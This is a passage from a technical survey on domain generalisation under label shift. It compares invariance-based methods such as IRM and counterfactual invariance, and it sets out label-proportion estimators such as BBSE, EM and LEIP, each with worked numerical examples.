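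In domain generalisation, the bounds apply between domains whose feature distributions match, which are normally the training domains. The learner has labels in all of them, so any errors that matching forces show up in the training error. The features may well have a different distribution in the test domain. Suppose every training domain has 30% positives and the test domain has 10%. A perfect feature then satisfies marginal invariance across the training domains and stays perfect in the test domain, which is consistent with the bounds.

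If the training domains differ in label proportions, the harm to a new domain depends on which of them it resembles. The network that matched the 50% and 10% domains did so by mislabelling four ninths of the negatives in the 10% domain. It would make no errors at a new hospital whose images look like those of the 50% domain, but it would produce the same false positives at one that resembled the 10% domain. Akuzawa and colleagues give a similar warning about test domains that resemble one of the training domains. The bound by Wu, Guo and colleagues for several training domains includes a separate term for how well alignment among them carries over to the test domain. The learner cannot estimate this term from the training domains alone.

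A method designed to equalize P(Z) across domains may not succeed. With a weak penalty, a network can keep most of the difference in P(Z) that accurate prediction requires. CORAL compares only means and covariances, which can match even when a classifier's predicted rates differ. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether the bounds constrain a particular model. For two classes, an easy first check is to compare the share of predicted positives across the training domains. If it varies as much as the true share does, these theorems don't force any errors.

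## Proofs about features that are invariant given the label

Matching P(Z|Y) avoids the errors that matching P(Z) forces under label shift, but the best classifier on the matched features still depends on the label proportions. A second group of theorems therefore addresses when one classifier can work well in several domains and how large its error can be in a new one. The answers depend heavily on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

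### Causal and anti-causal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of prediction problem. In causal prediction the input X causes the label Y, and in anti-causal prediction Y causes X. The paper's example of anti-causal prediction is handwriting recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anti-causal, because the disease causes the symptoms.

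If the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In an anti-causal problem, the mechanism is P(X|Y) and the distribution of the cause is P(Y). A change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) fixed is strict label shift. In a causal problem, the mechanism is P(Y|X), so a change in P(X) alone is covariate shift.

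Label proportions can change in a causal problem too, but P(X|Y) usually changes with them. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, give the example of smoking, which may be more common among one hospital's patients than another's while its effect on lung cancer stays the same. To compare the two cases, we can keep the numbers of the running example but reverse the direction of cause, so that Z is a risk factor. The disease affects 80% of people with the factor and 20% of people without it. The factor is present in 50% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another.

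| | Sign that the disease causes | Risk factor that causes the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | 50% → 10% | 50% → 26% |
| Z=1 among positives | 80% → 80% | 80% → 31% |
| Z=1 among negatives | 20% → 20% | 20% → 3% |
| Positives among cases with Z=1 | 80% → 31% | 80% → 80% |
| Positives among cases with Z=0 | 20% → 3% | 20% → 20% |

The sign has label-conditional invariance but not predictive invariance, and the reverse is true of the risk factor. Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version of the right-hand column. If Y is a function of a discrete input plus random label noise, and only P(X) differs between domains, then matching P(Z|Y) almost surely rules out every non-trivial representation with a stable P(Y|Z).

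Schölkopf and colleagues prove no theorems, and their argument depends on assumptions, including that X and Y have no unobserved common cause. Age is a likely common cause in the breast mass data because it affects both cancer risk and the appearance of breast tissue. The patients' ages also differed between collections.

People can also disagree about which way the causation runs. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two imaginary graduate students, Eric and Irma. Irma repeats the point about handwritten digits. Eric replies that most supervised learning problems, including image classification, are causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the image. If annotators work almost deterministically and in the same way in every domain, P(Y|X) is stable. Irma then gives the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, where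 the tumour causes both the image and the label. The same X-rays could thus pose a causal problem if the label records a radiologist's reading and an anti-causal one if it records a laboratory test.

The disagreement matters only for ambiguous inputs. If every image has just one possible label, P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 in every domain, whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image.

### Why a stable feature still needs a different classifier

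Suppose P(Z|Y) is the same in every domain. Writing Bayes' rule for each of two classes and dividing one by the other gives

log [P(Y=1|Z) / P(Y=0|Z)] = log [P(Z|Y=1) / P(Z|Y=0)] + log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)].

The first term on the right is the same in every domain, but the second, the prior log-odds, depends on the label proportions. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, the prior log-odds fall from log 1 = 0 to log(1/9) ≈ −2.2, so the log-odds of every case fall by 2.2, whatever its features. For a case with the radiologist's sign, they fall from 1.39 to −0.81, which corresponds to the drop from 80% to 31% in the table.

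*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models stable features as normally distributed around a different mean in each class. The best classifier multiplies the features by a slope that depends only on the means and the variance, then adds an intercept equal to the prior log-odds. The paper keeps the label proportions fixed, but the formula implies that varying them would change only the intercept.

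IRM requires P(Y|Z) to be equal across domains, so this change in the intercept makes it rule out features that are stable given the label. The exception is a feature that determines Y, because the log-odds are then infinite and subtracting 2.2 changes nothing. Features that nearly determine Y violate IRM's condition only slightly. If the sign were present in 99% of positives and 1% of negatives, a case with it would have a 99% probability of being positive in the first domain and 92% in the second. If the sign were present in 99.9% of positives and 0.1% of negatives, the probabilities would be 99.9% and 99.1%.

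IRMv1, the practical version, is weaker than this condition because it tests only whether rescaling the model's output would improve the fit. Suppose a model outputs log-odds of log 4 for cases with the sign and −log 4 for cases without it. The sign points to the wrong class for 20% of positives and 20% of negatives, so any multiple of this output has the same average loss at 50% positives as at 10%, and the best multiplier is 1 in both domains. The penalty is therefore zero, although the model gives cases with the sign an 80% probability of being positive in both domains, and the correct probability at 10% positives is 31%. IRMv1 can thus accept a stable feature without making the probabilities correct.

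### A guarantee for equal label proportions

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a property of single predictions. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to an attribute S (Z in the paper) if changing S, with everything else held fixed, would never change its output. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" suggests a different genre but should not change the predicted rating.

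Nobody observes the same review in both versions, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of counterfactual invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. In an anti-causal problem, where the reviewer's rating affects the text, the outputs of a counterfactually invariant predictor are independent of S within each class. In a causal problem where S and Y have a common cause, the outputs are independent of S overall. These conditions are label-conditional and marginal invariance, with values of S in place of domains. Each is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance in its setting.

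The guarantee covers test domains that have the same causal structure as the training domain but differ from it in how strongly S and Y are associated. It also requires P(Y) to be the same in training and test. For squared error or cross-entropy in an anti-causal problem, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest test loss of all counterfactually invariant predictors. X* denotes the part of the input that S does not affect. The proof has three steps.

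1. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X*, so the best one in each domain predicts P(Y|X*).
2. P(X*|Y) is the same in both domains, because within a class X* is independent of whatever links S to Y.
3. By Bayes' rule, an equal P(X*|Y) and an equal P(Y) give an equal P(Y|X*).

The proof uses equal label proportions only in the third step. If the proportions differ, the log-odds are off by the change in the prior log-odds, an error that the label weights can correct. In this setting, label shift therefore affects only the classifier on top of the features, not the choice of features.

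The best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss. Veitch and colleagues show this with an example in which the only feature equals 1 when Y and S are both 1, and 0 otherwise. This feature would help in every domain, but S affects it, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore it. The best invariant predictor does have the lowest worst-case loss under further conditions, the main one being that features of this mixed kind add no information about the label beyond what X* and S provide.

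They tested the theory on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted from a review whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and S was whether the review was favourable. They sampled the training data so that 30% of favourable reviews and 70% of unfavourable ones had the tag. Penalising differences between the two groups' outputs within each class made the model less sensitive to swapped adjectives and more accurate on test sets where the association was reversed. Penalising overall differences between the groups made it more sensitive to the swaps. The groups' label proportions differ by 40 points, so the two-class argument about matched distributions applies, and full matching would have forced an average error of at least 20%. These experiments support the choice of invariance, but every test set had balanced labels, so they do not test label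 shift between training and test.

### Three causal structures for several domains

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend this analysis to several training domains where S is unmeasured. Their main example is a system that screened photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. They assume that the causal relationships are the same in every domain and only the distribution of a hidden common cause of S and Y changes. They prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description. Each implies a different invariance for features that S does not affect.

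| Structure | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the inputs | Retinopathy from a photograph | P(Z\|Y) |
| Confounded outcome: stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause also affects it | Whether readers find a review helpful | P(Z) |
| Confounded descendant: stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause affects those features | Disease from a collection of medical tests | P(Y\|Z) |

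In the third structure, one classifier can be best in every domain, as IRM requires. In an anti-causal problem there is in general no such classifier, because P(Y) can change. Wang and Veitch repair IRM for this case by first weighting the classes in each domain to a common reference distribution P₀(Y). The weighted loss in domain e is

Σ P_e(y) · [P₀(y) / P_e(y)] · (average loss on class y) = Σ P₀(y) · (average loss on class y).

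If P(Z|Y) is the same in every domain, so is a classifier's average loss on each class. The weighted loss is then the same function of the classifier in every domain, so one classifier minimises it in all of them. In the running example, with equal class proportions as the reference, positives in the 10% domain get a weight of 5 and negatives a weight of about 0.56. After weighting, a case with the sign is positive with probability 0.80 in both domains.

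The same weighting is harmful when the feature causes the label. For the risk factor, balancing the classes at the second hospital changes the probabilities of disease from 80% and 20% to 92% and 42%, which makes a stable relationship unstable. Wang and Veitch report that researchers routinely balance classes when they use IRM, often without documenting it. By their analysis, this changes the causal assumption behind the method.

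They demonstrate both effects with two binary features. The first agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The second agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The share of positives ranges from 10% to 90% across the training domains and is 50% in the test domain. When the label causes both features, IRMv1 relies heavily on the second, and its listed outputs give a test accuracy of 42.5%. With weighting, the model uses only the first feature and reaches the optimal 75%. When the first feature causes the label instead, IRMv1 reaches 75% and the weighted version gives the same output for every input.

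In the first of these failures, the stable first feature errs equally often in both classes, so a model that used it alone could have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero in all four domains. IRMv1 instead found a model with a lower training loss. Label shift still changed the outcome, since IRMv1 finds the right predictor when the classes are balanced. It probably let models that use the second feature keep the penalty low.

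IRM's best-known success involves no label shift. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, where a model has to tell low digits from high ones although 25% of the labels are wrong and the colour of the digit predicts the label better than its shape. In the test domain, the link between colour and label is reversed. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy there and ERM 17.1%. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the label proportions are the same in every domain, so matching P(Z|Y) could in principle have done equally well. Wang and Veitch similarly note that in the two-feature version with balanced classes, the data are consistent with the stable feature causing the label or the label causing the feature.

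IRM also has defects that do not depend on label shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues hold the label proportions fixed throughout and prove that IRM with linear features relies on unstable ones unless there are more training domains than unstable dimensions. For non-linear features, they construct a model that nearly satisfies the IRM objective but behaves like ERM on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different domain. Kamath and colleagues, who devised the original two-feature problem, found that IRMv1 can fail on it because IRMv1 only approximates IRM. Wong and colleagues study domains where P(Y|Z) is fixed and P(Z) changes, as with the risk factor. IRM can still find the right features there but needs more data. Risk extrapolation, a related method that penalises differences in loss between domains, can fail even with unlimited data if some cases are harder to classify than others.

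### How far the loss can grow

Although no classifier on stable features is best everywhere, its loss in a new domain follows a simple formula. Let P be the training domain, Q the test domain, and w(y) the label weight of class y. If P(Z|Y) is the same in both, the average loss on each class is too, and Wang and Veitch conclude that

test loss = average over P of w(Y) × loss.

This is an equality. For losses that are never negative it implies a bound:

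test loss ≤ (largest label weight) × training loss.

With 50% positives in training and 10% in the test domain, the largest weight is 1.8, so a classifier with a 20% training error has a test error of at most 36%. The test error is 36% if all the errors are false positives, with 40% of negatives misclassified, and 4% if they are all missed positives. The rule "positive when the sign is present" errs equally often in both classes, so its error stays at 20%.

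If we swap the domains, the largest weight is 5. In the 10% domain, the best rule based on the sign is to predict "negative" for everyone. This rule errs 10% of the time there and 50% in the new domain, exactly five times as often, whereas following the sign would have given an error of 20%.

Wang and Veitch are nevertheless optimistic. They argue that if the label proportions change little, the classifier that was best in training is nearly best in the test domain, and they add that "this kind of limited label shift seems common in practice". They offer no evidence of how common it is, but their first claim can be made precise.

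For log loss, consider the cost of using the old probabilities instead of the corrected ones. Since P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, P(Y,Z) and Q(Y,Z) differ exactly as much as the label distributions do, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). The chain rule for this divergence then gives

extra loss = KL(Q(Y)‖P(Y)) − KL(Q(Z)‖P(Z)) ≤ KL(Q(Y)‖P(Y)).

The limit on the right is 0.03 bits per case when positives fall from 50% to 40%, and 0.53 bits when they fall to 10%. In the second case, the actual extra loss for the sign is 0.36 bits. When P(Z) is matched instead, the smallest possible extra loss is the same 0.53 bits.

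A change in the share of positives can alter the correct probabilities without changing the best decision. Predicting "positive" exactly when the sign is present remains the best rule for any share between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, a case with the sign is more likely negative than positive, and above 80%, a case without it is more likely positive.

Whether a shift is limited also depends on the loss. In the pneumonia example, prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, so the error rate of a classifier on stable features can change by at most 4.9 percentage points. But the label weight for pneumonia is 50, so if the loss counts only missed cases, the average loss can grow fiftyfold. In the breast mass data, the largest weight is 3.8 for a classifier trained at Emory and used on iCAD's images. In the opposite direction, the weight for benign masses is about 166 because only 2 of iCAD's 449 masses were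 benign, and the bound is almost useless.

The formula and both limits require P(Z|Y) to be the same in the test domain, which a learner with no data from that domain cannot check.

### Domains ordered in time

When domains are successive periods, a learner may be able to forecast the next one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, consider m training domains in order and a test domain that comes directly after them. A single map turns each domain into a forecast of the next, and the learner trains a classifier on the forecast of the test domain. Let λ be the most that the best map's forecast error differs between any two domains, including the test domain. Their bound has the form

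test loss ≤ loss on the forecast domain + √2 · G · (√A + √B + √B′ + √λ),

where G is the range of the loss. A is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the forecast and actual label proportions in the training domains, here in natural units instead of bits. B and B′ are the corresponding averages for P(X|Y), weighted by the forecast and the actual proportions. (The paper has G/√2 where this version has √2 · G, but the steps of its proof lead to the larger constant.)

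The term A measures errors in forecasting label proportions, so label shift alone does not make it large. If positives fall from 50% to 40%, 30% and 20%, a map that continues the trend correctly has A = 0. A map that always forecasts 50% when the truth is 10% has A ≈ 0.10, which adds about 0.45 to the bound on the error rate. The true difference in error can be as large as 0.40, as it is for a classifier that always predicts "positive".

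Wang and colleagues then simplify the bound by assuming that the label distribution does not change over time, which sets A to zero. The simplified bound gives a learner no reason to forecast label proportions, even when they follow a clear trend. It can also hide a late change. If the proportions are constant throughout training and first change in the test domain, A is zero in the training data, and the change enters the bound only through λ, which nobody can observe in advance.

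Their algorithm follows the simplified bound. Each training step draws the same number of examples of every class from two consecutive domains. It averages the features of each class in the earlier domain and classifies examples from the later one by their distance to these averages. Neither the sampling nor the classification accounts for how common each class is. If the resulting probabilities were accurate for balanced classes, the log-odds would be 2.2 too high in a test domain with 10% positives, as in the running example. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues suggest weighting or resampling by the class ratios between domains when the labels shift. For a future domain, those ratios would have to be forecast.

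Their experiments provide little evidence about the missing term. The algorithm's largest gain over ERM, 95.0% accuracy against 63.9%, came on synthetic data where the input distribution stays the same across domains and the class boundary rotates from one domain to the next.

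## Theory of estimating test label proportions without test labels

A classifier that uses stable features needs the label proportions of the test domain to make the best decisions. Under label shift, unlabelled inputs from that domain can be enough to estimate these proportions. In the running example, when the share of positives falls from 50% to 10%, the share of cases with the radiologist's sign falls from 50% to 26%. The estimators below reverse this calculation, inferring the share of positives from the share of cases with the sign.

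### When unlabelled inputs determine the proportions

Let Z be anything computed from the input, such as a feature or a classifier's prediction. If P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, then

Q(Z) = Σ Q(y) P(Z|Y=y),

summed over the classes. Labelled training data give P(Z|Y=y), unlabelled test data give Q(Z), and only the proportions Q(y) are unknown. The equation has a unique and correct solution under three conditions.

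Q(Z) determines the test label proportions uniquely if P(Z|Y) is fixed and the class distributions P(Z|Y=y) are linearly independent. If two different sets of proportions gave the same Q(Z), subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of the class distributions that is zero everywhere, which linear independence rules out. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* and show that without independence some problems have several solutions. In the earlier three-class example, where the feature is either "a" or "b", two different sets of proportions produce "a" half the time, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

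The third condition is that every class in the test domain also occurs in training. Suppose 10% of test cases are positive, 80% are negative, and 10% have a disease that was absent from training and produces the sign half the time. The sign then occurs in 29% of cases, and solving the equation for two classes gives 15% positives instead of 10%. A training class can be absent from the test domain without causing this problem.

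Luo and Ren used the same equation and independence condition to show that marginal and label-conditional invariance cannot both hold under label shift. These methods estimate the new label proportions from the same change in P(Z) that DANN tries to remove.

### Estimation from a confusion matrix

An image has far too many possible values to estimate P(X|Y) directly. Lipton and colleagues therefore take Z to be the prediction Ŷ of an existing classifier. Since Ŷ depends only on X, a fixed P(X|Y) implies a fixed P(Ŷ|Y). Substituting into the equation above, and writing Q(y) as w(y)P(y), gives

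Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) Q(y) = Σ P(ŷ, y) w(y).

The classifier's confusion matrix C contains the probability P(ŷ, y) of each prediction occurring together with each true label in the training domain. If μ is the list of prediction shares in the test domain, then μ = Cw, so the label weights are w = C⁻¹μ. This method is called black-box shift estimation (BBSE).

In the running example, let the classifier predict "positive" when it finds the sign. In the 50% domain, 40% of all cases are positives with the sign, 10% are negatives with it, 10% are positives without it, and 40% are negatives without it. In the test domain, 26% of predictions are positive. The two equations are

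0.4 w(1) + 0.1 w(0) = 0.26

0.1 w(1) + 0.4 w(0) = 0.74,

and their solution is w(1) = 0.2 and w(0) = 1.8. The share of positives is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

For two classes there is a shorter formula. If the classifier predicts "positive" for a share a of positives, a share b of negatives and a share r of all test cases, then

share of positives = (r − b) / (a − b),

which here is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the method in 1966 to compare screening tests with reference tests.

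Counting positive predictions would have given 26%, which is too high. When positives are rare in training, counting can instead give an estimate that is too low. Suppose the August pneumonia model finds 60% of pneumonia cases. If it flags 0.1% of patients when 0.1% are ill, it must also flag about 0.04% of healthy patients. If it then flags 5% of patients in January, the formula gives a prevalence of about 8.3%, while counting gives 5%.

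The method works even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or overconfident, as long as C is invertible, which is the independence condition applied to predictions. Lipton and colleagues estimate C on labelled data that the classifier did not train on, because a network usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new cases. Under the three conditions, the label proportions change if and only if the proportions of predicted labels change, so a standard comparison of the predictions in the two domains can also test for label shift. When Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from the MNIST training and validation images, this test detected the shift more reliably than a test that compared the images themselves.

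### Weak classifiers and regularisation

The formula divides by a − b, so a worse classifier magnifies random errors in r more. With 1,000 unlabelled test cases, the share of cases with the sign has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 points for the estimated share of positives. For a classifier that predicts "positive" for 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, a − b is 0.1 and the standard error of the estimate is 16 points. This classifier would need about 46,000 test cases to match the precision that the sign gives with 1,000.

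For any number of classes k, the smallest singular value of C, written σ, plays the part of a − b. It is the factor by which C multiplies a change in the weights in the direction where C shrinks such changes most, so inverting C magnifies noise most in that direction. With n labelled cases and m unlabelled ones, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

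The value of σ is 0.3 for the sign and 0.05 for the weak classifier, so the bound is 36 times larger for the weak classifier. The bound also grows with ‖w‖², so large label weights make estimation harder. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal class proportions in the training data if the collector can choose them and the test proportions are unknown.

The bound shows how the error scales but is too loose for planning a study. The constant in the proof is 80, and the theorem applies to the sign only when there are at least about 8,000 labelled cases. With 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled cases, the bound limits the error in the weights to about 2.3. Ignoring the shift and setting both weights to 1 would give an error of 1.1.

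Lipton and colleagues suggest several remedies for a singular or nearly singular matrix. The classifier's probabilities can replace its yes-or-no predictions, which helps when a rare class is never the top prediction. Merging classes that the classifier confuses allows accurate estimates for the others. Their algorithm leaves all weights at 1 if σ is below a chosen limit. It also replaces negative weights, which can arise by chance, with zero. For example, if 18% of test predictions are positive, the formula for the sign gives −3%.

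Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replace the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. Their method, RLLS, adds a penalty on the distance of the weights from 1, so that uncertain evidence moves the weights less. A simple version of the idea is to

minimise ‖Cw − μ‖² + λ‖w − 1‖².

In the running example, the penalty multiplies the estimated departure of each weight from 1 by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.9 for the sign, and the estimated share of positives is 14%. The factor is 0.2 for the weak classifier, whose standard error with 1,000 test cases falls from 16 points to 3. But its estimate averages 42% when the true share is 10%, so the penalty does more harm than good. With only 100 test cases the penalty would help, because the standard error without it would be 50 points.

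Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that RLLS improved accuracy over earlier methods, especially with small samples and large shifts. The improvement with small samples fits this calculation. The improvement with large shifts is more surprising, because the bias from a fixed penalty grows with the shift, but it may occur because errors in estimating C also matter more when the weights are large. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also prove a bound on the test loss of a classifier trained with the estimated weights. The bound depends on the complexity of the set of classifiers but not on the number of input dimensions.

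### Estimation by maximum likelihood

BBSE discards everything about an input except the predicted class. An older method, which Saerens and co-workers published in 2002, uses the classifier's probabilities. It chooses the label weights under which the observed test inputs are most likely:

maximise the average over test inputs x of log Σ w(y) P(y|x),

subject to Σ w(y) P(y) = 1 and no negative weights. The sum inside the logarithm is Q(x)/P(x) under label shift. The objective is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best one.

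Saerens and co-workers maximise it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training proportions and repeats two steps.

1. Correct the probabilities of every test case by Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the proportions.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all test cases. The result is the new estimate.

In the running example, the uncorrected probability of being positive is 0.80 with the sign and 0.20 without it. The first average over the test cases is 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.20 = 35.6%. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 35.6% lowers them to 0.69 and 0.12, and the next average is 26.9%. The third is 21.7%, the tenth is 11.9%, and the sequence approaches 10%. At 10%, the corrected probabilities are 0.308 and 0.027, and their average is again 10%.

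Tasche extends the EM algorithm from classes to labels of any kind, such as a motor insurer's claim sizes, and proves that no step worsens the fit to the test inputs. The best fit may still be poor. Under label shift, the sign must occur in 20% to 80% of cases, whatever the label proportions. If it occurs in 15% of test cases, EM moves towards 0% positives, and BBSE without clipping gives −8%. In a large sample, a frequency this far below 20% shows that P(Z|Y) has changed or that the test domain contains a new class.

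### Calibration and the two sources of error

The likelihood method needs more accurate probabilities than BBSE does. Suppose an overconfident network outputs 0.9 and 0.1 where the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Its decisions are the same, so BBSE still gives 10%. The likelihood method now in effect assumes that the sign occurred in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. It solves 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26 and gets q = 20%, no matter how many test cases there are.

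If the reported probability is v and the true one is a, the error in this symmetric example is

(v − a)(1 − 2q) / (2v − 1).

The error in the estimated test proportion is proportional to both the miscalibration and the distance of the true test proportion from 50%. Garg and colleagues derive an error with the same two factors for a threshold classifier on two normal distributions. An overconfident model can therefore give accurate estimates on test data with balanced classes but fail when the shift is large.

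Garg and colleagues require canonical calibration: among all training-domain cases that receive a given list of probabilities, each class must occur with its listed probability. Together with linear independence, this makes the likelihood estimate converge to the true weights. The classifier does not have to use all the information in the input. A model that outputs only 0.8 or 0.2 according to the sign is calibrated, even if a better model could separate the cases further.

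Neural networks usually need an adjustment to come close to this condition. Temperature scaling divides all the network's outputs by one number, fitted on held-out labelled data, before converting them to probabilities. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) also adds a constant for each class. Without these constants, a network that consistently overestimates one class would make that class seem more common in the test domain, even when its proportion has not changed. According to Garg and colleagues, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that the likelihood method did worse than BBSE on raw network outputs but much better than BBSE and RLLS after BCTS.

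Garg and colleagues explain this by breaking each method into two choices, which variable Z to compare between the domains and how to solve Q(Z) = Σ Q(y) P(Z|y). BBSE compares predicted classes and solves linear equations, while the likelihood method compares lists of probabilities and minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence. A confusion matrix is a crude calibrator, since it shows how often each class is correct among the cases with a given prediction. When Garg and colleagues used these frequencies as the probabilities in the likelihood method, it performed about as well as BBSE on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With BCTS, the likelihood method had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than its competitors, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the finer probabilities rather than the way of solving the equation.

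Suppose the radiologist in the running example records the sign as strong or weak. A strong sign occurs in 40% of positives and 2% of negatives, and a weak sign occurs in 40% of positives and 18% of negatives. BBSE merges the two grades because both lead to the prediction "positive". If 10% of test cases are positive, 1,000 cases with recorded grades give as precise an estimate of that proportion as about 1,700 cases without them.

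The main bound of Garg and colleagues separates two sources of error:

error in the weights ≤ (1/σ′) · [a term of order 1/√m + constant × calibration error].

Here σ′ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at its maximum, which depends on how well the probabilities separate the classes. More unlabelled data reduces only the first term. The calibration error is at most the lowest error the chosen calibration method can reach, plus a term of order 1/√n for n labelled validation cases. A method that is too simple leaves some error with any amount of data, while a very flexible one needs more labelled cases.

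### Newer estimators

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose LEIP, a method that needs only one correction per test case in its main pass. It first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and counts their classes. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each one's class probabilities using the proportions counted so far and adding its most probable class to the count. A final pass corrects the probabilities of all the test cases using the resulting proportions and counts the classes again.

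They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial label shifts drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the classes are. In one of their examples with α = 0.1, one of the ten classes makes up 44% of the test data and three are practically absent. The table gives mean squared errors in the label weights, multiplied by 1,000, for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and 2,500 validation cases. Vector scaling is another calibration method with a separate adjustment for each class.

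| Estimator | No calibration | BCTS | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLS | 5.27 | 4.66 | 4.07 |
| EM | 14.06 | 3.16 | 0.89 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 | 0.78 |

Counting predictions without any correction had an error of 50.1. With BCTS or vector scaling, LEIP had the lowest error in every setting listed for both data sets. On MNIST with temperature scaling, however, EM was better in all nine settings, so the results do not fully support Zhang and colleagues' claim that LEIP consistently outperforms EM under different calibrations. For this shift on CIFAR-10, the choice of calibration made more difference than the choice between EM and LEIP.

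LEIP counts each case's most probable class, so it depends on an accurate classifier. In the running example, every case has the same confidence of 0.80, so LEIP accepts all the predictions at once and counts 26% positives. At that prevalence, a case with the sign is still more likely positive than negative, so the final pass changes nothing. LEIP therefore returns 26% even with unlimited data and perfect calibration, while EM and BBSE find the correct 10%. This weakness would hardly show on MNIST, where ambiguous images are rare.

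Better estimates of the proportions also did little to improve Zhang and colleagues' classifiers. At α = 0.1, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average share of each class that the classifier correctly identified. For milder shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant. Bayes' rule should produce the first result, because the classifier with the fewest errors overall misses cases from rare classes, like one that predicts "negative" for everyone.

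Researchers sometimes want the proportion itself, with a confidence interval. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, construct an estimator with the smallest variance that any regular estimator can have in large samples. For the share of positives, with Y equal to 1 or 0, it has the form

average of b(X) over the test inputs + average of w(Y) · (Y − b(X)) over the training cases.

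The function b must average 1 over positives and 0 over negatives. The first part then has the right expected value, and the second has an expected value of zero. In the running example, only one function of the sign qualifies, with b = 4/3 for cases with the sign and −1/3 for cases without it. The first part is 0.26 × 4/3 − 0.74 × 1/3 = 0.10, the same as the BBSE estimate. With more detailed inputs, many functions qualify, and Lee and colleagues derive the one with the lowest variance. That choice depends on the unknown label weights, so they begin with a guess. Even if the guess is wrong, the resulting estimates converge to the true weights, and the method then uses these estimates to choose b again.

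In simulations with a continuous label, the estimator's mean squared error was 7% higher than with the true weights, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 421,238 labelled microscope images from 2013 to estimate the number of plankton among 329,832 unlabelled images from 2014. Their estimate was 39,152, with an interval from 38,935 to 39,369. Prediction-powered inference, an earlier method, gave almost the same estimate with an interval about 20 times as wide. Both methods assume that plankton looked the same in the two years. Lee and colleagues do not compare their estimate with a true count, so the narrow interval is evidence of precision only if that assumption holds.

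### When the appearance of a class also changes

Conditional shift biases all these estimators, because the confusion matrix from training no longer describes the test domain. Suppose a new scanner produces the sign in 30% of negatives instead of 20%, and still in 80% of positives. If 10% of test cases are positive, the sign occurs in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of test cases. BBSE uses the old rates and estimates (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 25% positives.

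In general, if the rates in the test domain are a′ and b′ and the true share of positives is q, the bias is

[q(a′ − a) + (1 − q)(b′ − b)] / (a − b).

When positives are rare, changes among the negatives bias the estimate most. A 10-point rise in the false positive rate adds 15 points to the estimate, while a 10-point fall in the true positive rate subtracts only 1.7. More test data does not reduce this bias, and a weaker classifier increases it.

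An error in the estimated prevalence can cancel the benefit of the correction. If the estimate is 25%, a case with the sign has a corrected probability of 57%, so the classifier labels it positive even though the true probability in the new domain is 23%.

Someone who sees only the binary sign cannot detect the problem, since 25% positives would explain the data perfectly, but more detailed features can expose it. If the additional false positives all have a weak sign, then 5.8% of test cases have a strong sign and 29.2% a weak one. With 25% positives and no conditional shift, the figures would be 11.5% and 23.5%. Lipton and colleagues propose a general check of this kind, which weights the training cases by the estimated label weights and compares their features with those of the test cases. A difference larger than sampling error shows that label shift is the wrong model, though the model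 can also be wrong when the difference is small.

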